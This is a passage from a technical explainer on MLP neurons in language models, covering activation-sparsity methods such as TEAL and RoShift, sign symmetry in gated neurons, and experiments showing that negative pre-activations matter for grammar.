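The restricted version did less harm to other topics, perhaps partly because it changed fewer values. But those topics still lost 48 points, so the ranges for different topics must overlap a good deal in this model. The separation was cleaner in a version of GPT-2 trained to classify the articles, where the other topics lost 6 points instead of 16.

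### Skipping neurons to save computation

Setting small activations to zero can make a model run faster. To generate each token, the program has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a neuron's activation is exactly zero, its output weights have no effect, so the program doesn't need to fetch them. If a gated neuron's gate value is zero, the program can skip the plain weights as well.

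Models with ReLU neurons allow this saving without any change in output, but most current models produce almost no exact zeros. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) put ReLU into two models built without it, then trained them on another 30 billion tokens so they could adapt. In Falcon 7B, which had GELU neurons, the share of zero activations rose from 1% to 94%, while average accuracy on nine tests fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. In Llama 7B, where ReLU replaced the SiLU in the gate, the share of zeros rose from 0% to 62%, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.1%.

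More of Llama's neurons stayed on because many of its gate pre-activations were only slightly above zero. When Mirzadeh and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pre-activation before applying ReLU, about 95% of the outputs were zero, and accuracy after retraining was about the same as with ordinary ReLU. This shows that a model can learn to do without small activations, but the original model may still have used them, since retraining may have shifted their function to other neurons.

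*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test because it leaves the weights unchanged. Its method, TEAL, first runs the model on ordinary text and records the values that enter each weight matrix. It then sets a threshold for each matrix so that a chosen share of these values, such as 50%, is closer to zero than the threshold. On new text, TEAL replaces every value closer to zero than the threshold with zero and skips the corresponding weights.

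A threshold of 0.5, for example, sets every activation with an absolute value below 0.5 to zero, so 4.1, −2.2, 0.6, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 become 4.1, −2.2, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. The threshold is the same for every token, so the share of values removed varies between tokens.

Liu and colleagues calculated how much error to expect in a matrix's output if the values and weights were independent and followed normal distributions:

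relative error = √(p − 2t × φ(t))

Here p is the share of values removed, t is the threshold in standard deviations, and φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. Removing the smallest half of the values puts the threshold at 0.67 and gives an error of 27% of the output's length, compared with 71% for removing a random half. The activations of MLP neurons are more concentrated around zero than a normal distribution. They are closer to a Laplace distribution, for which a similar calculation gives an error of about 18%.

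### The cost in predictions

The table shows TEAL's results for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy covers six tests, one of which consists of grade-school math problems.

| Share of values removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy | Accuracy on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.87 | 68.1% | 49.8% |
| 25% | 5.94 | 67.7% | 48.9% |
| 40% | 6.21 | 66.2% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 6.67 | 63.4% | 38.1% |
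| 65% | 9.06 | 53.0% | 17.5% |

Removing the smallest quarter of the activations had almost no effect. Removing half raised perplexity, meaning that the model gave the actual next token about 12% less probability on a typical prediction. Removing 90% pushed perplexity above 400,000. The effect also varied by task. With half the activations removed, accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell by only two points, but the score on math problems fell by nearly a quarter. A worked solution runs over many tokens, so slightly worse predictions have more chances to make the answer wrong.

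When Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, they removed values only in the second half of each text, because removing them at the first few tokens did much more damage. Later positions attend most heavily to those first tokens, and massive activations usually appear there. Removing values everywhere except at those tokens gave nearly the same perplexity as removing them in the second half alone.

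TEAL removes values from the inputs to attention as well as from MLP neurons, so its percentages are not shares of neurons. Liu and colleagues' tests of an earlier method, CATS, are more informative about neurons because CATS leaves attention alone. It sets a gated neuron to zero when its gate value is small. In Llama 2 7B, removing 56% of the neurons raised perplexity from 5.07 to 5.52, and removing 90% raised it to 43.8. These figures probably overstate the harm from removing small activations, because CATS uses only the gate value and may remove a neuron with a large activation due to a large plain sum.

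Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large weights can make a small activation matter, but found that thresholding by size worked well anyway.

### Small compared with zero or with the usual value

*RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared TEAL with newer methods on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. WINA, from 2026, ranks each value by its size times the length of the vector of weights it multiplies. LaRoSA, from 2025, first rotates the vectors so that a few coordinates hold most of their length. The table gives average accuracy on eleven tests by the percentage of multiplications avoided. The unchanged models averaged 64.1% accuracy.

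| Method | 40% avoided | 50% avoided | 60% avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRoSA | 61.8% | 58.7% | 51.9% |
| WINA | 62.4% | 60.3% | 55.0% |
| TEAL | 62.6% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| RoShift | 62.9% | 62.5% | 60.7% |

RoShift owes much of its lead to a different definition of small. Song and colleagues noticed that a SiLU neuron's gate values often cluster around a point other than zero. They find the median gate value of each neuron, m, and split the activation into two parts:

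activation = (gate value − m) × plain sum + m × plain sum

The program skips the first part when the gate value is close to its median, but always keeps the second part. This takes little compute because m is fixed and the plain sum is a weighted sum of the inputs, so one precomputed matrix gives the combined output of the second part for all the neurons in a layer.

Suppose a neuron's gate value is usually −0.2. On a token where the gate value is −0.2 and the plain sum is 5, the activation is −1, and RoShift reproduces that activation exactly while skipping the neuron. On a token where the gate value is 0, the activation is also 0, so TEAL or CATS would skip the neuron. RoShift may keep it, because a gate value of 0 is unusual for this neuron.

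Song and colleagues removed half the activations in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed those closest to zero, average accuracy fell from 63.9% to 52.4%. It fell only to 58.6% when they instead removed the gate values closest to their medians and set them to those medians. Taking the length of the weights into account when choosing which inputs to attention and the gates to remove added only about half a point. As with massive activations, setting values to their usual level did less harm than setting them to zero.

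Other recent methods vary how much they remove. *ActTail* (2026) argues against removing the same share of activations throughout the model, because some components matter more than others and accuracy suffers at high shares. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) adjusts the share by layer and, within limits, by token. It had lower perplexity and higher accuracy than both TEAL and WINA on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, especially when removing a large share. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) runs the full MLP for some tokens, which it identifies using a fixed lookup table.

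Some tokens seem to need fewer neurons than others. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty that pushes activations toward zero. The fewest neurons were active on pieces of web addresses and on beginnings such as "doesn" and "couldn", after which the next token is easy to predict. With suitable training, a model can skip most of its neurons. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which 93.5% of neurons contributed so weakly that they could be skipped, which made the model 4.1 times as fast.

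### How both results can be true

Oikarinen and Weng measured how one neuron's effect is spread over many inputs, whereas thresholding measures what happens on one input when many neurons lose their small contributions together. A toy example with five neurons and five texts can produce both results. Each number in the example is how much a neuron adds to the correct next word's lead.

| Neuron | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
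|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| K | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| L | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| M | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| N | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Lead | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neuron J has a total absolute effect of 9, of which 4 (44%) comes from texts where its contribution is small. The same is true of every other neuron. But setting all twenty small contributions to zero leaves every lead at 5, because the small contributions on each text cancel out.

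In a real model, the effects of small activations cancel only partly. If a layer's activations follow a normal distribution, the smaller half makes up 20% of the sum of their absolute values but only 7% of the sum of their squares. When many neurons add vectors that point in unrelated directions, the sum of squares better predicts the length of the total. The predicted error of 27% comes from taking the square root of 0.07. Removing the smaller half can therefore discard a noticeable share of the individual effects and still change the layer's output only moderately.

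The two studies also define small activations differently. Oikarinen and Weng compared a neuron's activation with the same neuron's activations on other images, while TEAL compares it with a threshold shared by all neurons in a layer. With a threshold of 0.5, TEAL would keep an activation of 3 from a neuron that ranges from 2 to 9, even if that neuron were more active on most other images. It would remove even the highest activations of a neuron that never exceeds 0.3. Some of the effect that Oikarinen and Weng found at low activations may therefore come from values that thresholding would keep.

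Their percentages also come from an image classifier and varied a lot with depth even within that network. They are good evidence that top examples can miss most of a neuron's effect, but the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

### Whether a neuron near zero is idle

On a given text, a single neuron with an activation near zero usually adds little to the residual stream, and removing it would usually have little effect. The thresholding results support this for most neurons at most positions, though less so at the start of a text. But they don't show that all such neurons can be removed together with little effect. Removing half the values in Llama 3 8B lowered its score on math problems by a quarter, so an explanation that leaves out every small activation can miss part of what produced the answer.

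A neuron can also be inactive throughout one text and often active in another. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half the neurons in a ReLU model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed at zero throughout the first 150 tokens of a typical text. Only about 1% would have done so if each neuron had turned on at random for 3% of tokens, the average rate in that model. But the neurons a model can skip depend on the text. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, Liu and colleagues could remove about 60% of the neurons when the model processed one text at a time, but only about 38% for the same error when it processed four texts together and had to skip the same neurons for all of them.

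Thresholding also can't show whether a prediction would have been the same if the neuron had been active, because it makes only small changes, such as setting an activation of 0.02 to 0. Testing this requires raising the neuron's value, as in the earlier swap of neuron C, which changed the prediction from "apple" to "stone".

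## What negative activations do

Methods that rank neurons by the absolute value of their activations treat −3 and 3 alike, while OpenAI's procedure for describing neurons treated −3 as 0. Both choices depend on a guess about what a negative activation does. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers to get its activation, and the effect of a negative activation depends partly on which of the two is negative.

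### Two kinds of negative value

In a plain GELU or SiLU neuron, a negative activation always comes from a negative pre-activation. In a gated neuron, it can arise in two ways. The numbers below are for a SiLU gate.

| Gate pre-activation | Gate value | Plain sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 3.93 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

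In the second row, the gate is open (its pre-activation is clearly positive) and the plain sum is negative. Most strongly negative activations arise this way. In the third row, the gate value is the negative factor instead. In the last row, the pre-activation is negative and the activation is positive, so a pre-activation of either sign can produce an activation of the opposite sign.

### Why a negative activation need not suppress anything

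As noted earlier, reversing the signs of a gated neuron's plain weights, p, and output weights, o, leaves its behavior unchanged. With g for its gate weights, the vector it adds to the residual stream stays the same:

f(g · x) × (−p · x) × (−o) = f(g · x) × (p · x) × o

An activation of −4 with output weights that point away from "Paris" raises the logit of "Paris" just as much as an activation of 4 with output weights that point toward it.

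In OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers numbered from 0, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in layer 30 whose negative activations promote "when" and whose positive activations suppress it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues sorted into groups 23 of the neurons behind the answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas. Thirteen of them had negative activations, including three of the four "say a capital" neurons. One would expect a roughly even split like this if the signs were arbitrary.

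*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a more general symmetry: multiplying a gated neuron's plain weights by any nonzero number c and dividing its output weights by c doesn't change the model's behavior. Reversing the signs is the case where c is −1. If c is 10, the neuron's activation becomes ten times as large on every text, which could move it from the bottom of a ranking by activation to the top without changing any prediction.

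Rescaling a neuron's activation doesn't change activation times gradient, since the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. It also doesn't change activation times the length of the output weights. When Shilov and colleagues compared ways of picking neurons, that second score did hardly better than activation alone, so arbitrary scales can't be the main reason activation did so poorly there.

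### The two poles of a gated neuron

The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary, but the two poles respond to different inputs. Suppose a neuron has gate weights (1, 0) and plain weights (0, 1). An input of (3, 3) gives an activation of 8.6, and an input of (3, −3) gives −8.6. These inputs are at right angles to each other, so the texts that make the neuron strongly positive don't need to have anything in common with those that make it strongly negative.

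Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) generalize the example in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. When the gate's input is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is close to the product of two weighted sums. A strongly positive activation then means the input points along g + p, and a strongly negative one means it points along g − p. They found that these two directions are usually close to perpendicular, so they treat each gated neuron as two features with opposite output weights. Cammarata's count by poles divides neurons in the same way.

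Their work on transcoders supports this division. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features from a long list. Its training uses the vectors that enter and leave the whole MLP, not the activations of individual neurons. Even so, many of its features closely match a single neuron in both input and output weights. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the matched neurons had a median of two features each, typically one for each sign of the activation.

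The poles are still less independent than two separate neurons, because they share one set of output weights and so always have opposite direct effects.

### Strengthening and weakening

Comparing what a gated neuron detects with what it writes describes the neuron in a way that doesn't depend on the sign of its activation. Suppose the plain weights and the output weights both point in the direction for "review". The plain sum then measures how much of that direction the input contains, and the last column below shows how much of it the neuron adds.

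| Gate value | "Review" in the input | Activation | Added to "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| −0.2 | −3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When its gate is open, this neuron strengthens whatever is already in the input. If the input points away from "review", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes "review" down further. When the gate value is slightly negative, the neuron instead weakens what it detects. If its output weights pointed the opposite way, it would weaken what it detects when the gate is open and slightly strengthen it when the gate value is negative.

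Gerstner and Schütze measured this relation in twelve models using the cosine between each neuron's plain weights and output weights. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing the signs of both vectors leaves the cosine unchanged. They also compared the gate weights with the output weights, but ignored the sign of that cosine because the symmetry makes it arbitrary.

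In an enrichment neuron, the cosine between the plain and output weights is above 0.5. In a depletion neuron, it is below −0.5. Either type is called "conditional" if its gate weights point in some other direction. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen "review" only when the gate detects that a noun should come next.

In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also detected. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached about half. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. All twelve models had the same broad pattern. Many neurons in the early and middle layers were strengthening neurons, and the last few layers shifted toward weakening. The median cosine was positive in the earlier layers of every model and negative at the end.

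The names "strengthening" and "weakening" describe only part of what these neurons write. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction that the plain weights detect. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that an early strengthening neuron may detect "Ireland" and write a related idea such as "Dublin", and that late weakening neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They had not tested either suggestion by ablation.

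Models with plain neurons look different. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found weakening neurons mostly in the earlier layers. In OPT, Voita and colleagues found that most of the early word detectors they identified suppressed the word they detected. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* reports that about five in six neurons were weakening in 405-million-parameter GELU models trained for the study. Among the sixteen most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, more than 98% were weakening. The pattern appeared within the first few percent of training, but not when the researchers shuffled the word order in the training text.

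The same study gives a reason for caution about the twelve gated models. Its main measure includes the state of the activation function on real text, while Gerstner and Schütze used the weights alone. For the first layers of OLMo-1B, which has gated neurons, the weights alone suggest strengthening, but by the study's measure, a small change to the input produces an output that works against the change.

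Gates that are slightly negative most of the time could explain this, since a negative gate value turns strengthening into weakening. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports a related pattern in OLMo-7B, where neurons with a higher cosine between their plain and output weights had positive gate pre-activations less often. Many neurons that look like strengthening neurons from their weights may therefore have a small weakening effect most of the time.

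### A neuron for "again"

The tool GLUScope sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of its two sums. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurred and which texts gave the most extreme values for each. Neuron 9634 in the last layer has output weights close to the vector for "again", but its gate weights and plain weights both point away from that vector.

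| Gate pre-activation | Plain sum | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Texts with the largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Raises it | Not listed here | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Lowers it | 67.7% | Next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Lowers it | Not listed here | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Raises it | 17.3% | "Again" is a likely next word |

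The first and third combinations make up the remaining 15% of tokens. The clearest pattern is in the last row, where the gate value is slightly negative. These activations often occur on "once", where the model already gives "again" a fairly high score, and the neuron raises that score further.

A list of the neuron's highest activations would not show this. The activations in the first and last rows are both positive, but they can be much larger when the gate is open, so the texts with no obvious pattern would fill the top of the list.

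This neuron is also a real example of the sign symmetry. In Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper, its output weights point away from "again" and its activations after "once" are negative. In the 2026 version, the output weights point toward "again" and the same activations are positive, so the neuron's effect on "again" is unchanged.

Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because its output weights were easy to interpret, and they did not measure how much the prediction of "again" depends on it. This example shows that the small negative region can have a use we can understand, but not that such uses are common or important.

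### Removing only the negative pre-activations

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) removed the negative region from a small group of neurons to find out what depends on it. They chose the neurons by how their pre-activations were distributed. For each neuron, they collected pre-activations on Wikipedia text, using the gate pre-activation in gated models, and rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to match it. They call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

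A neuron's values can cluster in several places instead of forming a bell curve, and in GELU and SiLU models they did so largely below zero. Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different values for similar inputs. When Kong and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by that property instead, they found largely the same top 1% in each layer and got similar results in the later experiments.

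One neuron in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, a model with plain GELU neurons, shows how negative values can distinguish inputs. Kong and colleagues compared its pre-activations on 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten pairs whose pre-activations differed most relative to how similar the inputs were. Most involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU preserves some of the difference between such values. For example, it turns −3 into −0.004 but −0.75 into −0.17, so the neuron would add almost nothing at −3 and a small negative multiple of its output weights at −0.75.

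In the main experiment, Kong and colleagues replaced every negative pre-activation of the chosen neurons with zero. In a gated neuron, this closes the gate completely whenever it would have been slightly negative. Strongly negative activations from an open gate stay the same because their gate pre-activations are positive, so the experiment tests only the small negative region.

Altering 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and altering 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

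A model that predicts worse in general may also do worse at grammar, so Kong and colleagues added a second control. They made the same change to the neurons with the most ordinary distributions, adding more of these neurons until perplexity rose as much as it had with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took about 50% of the neurons in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. For Llama, the paper's text gives 35%, but its figure caption and the description of the benchmark tests give 40%. If 35% was the true match, the control in those tests changed somewhat too many neurons, which would exaggerate its damage to other abilities but make the lack of damage to grammar more striking.

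### Grammar compared with other abilities

Two sets of tests, BLiMP and TSE, measured grammar. Both use pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of them grammatical, and the score is how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers 67 kinds of contrast with 1,000 pairs each. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and concentrates on verb agreement, words such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a suitable context. Eight other tests covered science questions, common sense, reading and truthfulness. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

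| Model | Neurons altered in each layer | TSE | BLiMP | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% most unusual | −29.2 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% most ordinary | +1.5 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% most unusual | −30.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% most ordinary | +2.6 | −0.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% most unusual | −6.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% most ordinary | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

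In Llama, the change to Wasserstein neurons lowered the TSE grammar score from 84.4% to 55.2%, close to guessing, but lowered scores on the other tests by only about 4 points. The matched control left grammar intact and lowered the other scores by about 11 points. Changing a random 1% of neurons lowered the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points in any of the three models.

The contrast between grammar and other abilities is strong in Llama and Mistral, but depends heavily on TSE. Llama lost about as much on the eight other tests as on BLiMP, which covers a much wider range of grammar than TSE. The contrast is much weaker in Qwen, where altering the Wasserstein neurons did slightly more harm than the control on every measure. Truthfulness was an exception in Llama, where altering the Wasserstein neurons had a larger effect than altering the control group.

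Other results from Llama support a connection with grammar. Compared with the matched control, the extra prediction errors fell mainly on determiners such as "the", punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns, main verbs or adjectives. Kong and colleagues also altered four layers at a time. The early layers had the largest effect, and altering the first four alone increased errors on words like "ever" by 20 percentage points. Errors increased further as they altered more layers.

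They also tested Pythia 1.4B at different stages of training, altering the same 5% of neurons in each layer every time. As the distributions of these neurons' activations became less like a bell curve, removing the negative activations harmed grammar more. The two controls showed little or no such trend.

### How a small gate value can have a large effect

In a gated neuron, a large plain sum can make up for a small gate value. If the gate value is −0.25 and the plain sum is 8, setting the gate value to zero removes an activation of −2. This change is as large as the one from removing a neuron whose gate is open, with a gate value of 2 and a plain sum of 1.

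Pythia's plain neurons have no second factor, so multiplication can't explain the damage there. The damage may come from large output weights or from many small changes adding up. In Llama, 1% of neurons is about 143 in each layer, or nearly 4,600 in the whole model. Changes in early layers can also alter the inputs of every later layer.

Kong and colleagues also found that replacing SiLU with ReLU on the positive side alone had very little effect in the same kinds of neuron. Setting the positive values to zero did more harm than setting the negative ones to zero, so the positive region matters more overall, even in these neurons. The most damaging change made each negative gate value positive while keeping its size, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 when applied to 2% of neurons.

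They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. But changing a gate value from −0.2 to 0.2 moves it twice as far as changing it to 0, so we would expect more damage whatever the sign means. Flipping the sign also differs from the harmless reversal described earlier, because the output weights stay the same, so the neuron adds the opposite vector.

None of these changes set the negative values to their average, so some of the damage may come from removing a constant, as with massive activations, and not from losing the differences between tokens. The Pythia neuron that separates "for" from "the" suggests that the differences matter, but it is one neuron, and pairs with two negative values were less common in Llama. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that their method affects such pairs more than others, which makes it harder to tell whether grammar depends on separating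 inputs within the negative region.

Kong and colleagues also selected these neurons for their unusual distributions, and ran their main tests on a few models with at most 8 billion parameters. Removing negative pre-activations from a random 1% of neurons had almost no measurable effect on grammar. Removing them from the most ordinary 20% to 50% of neurons raised perplexity as much as removing them from the most unusual 1%, so a typical neuron's negative region seems to matter a little, and mostly when many neurons are involved.
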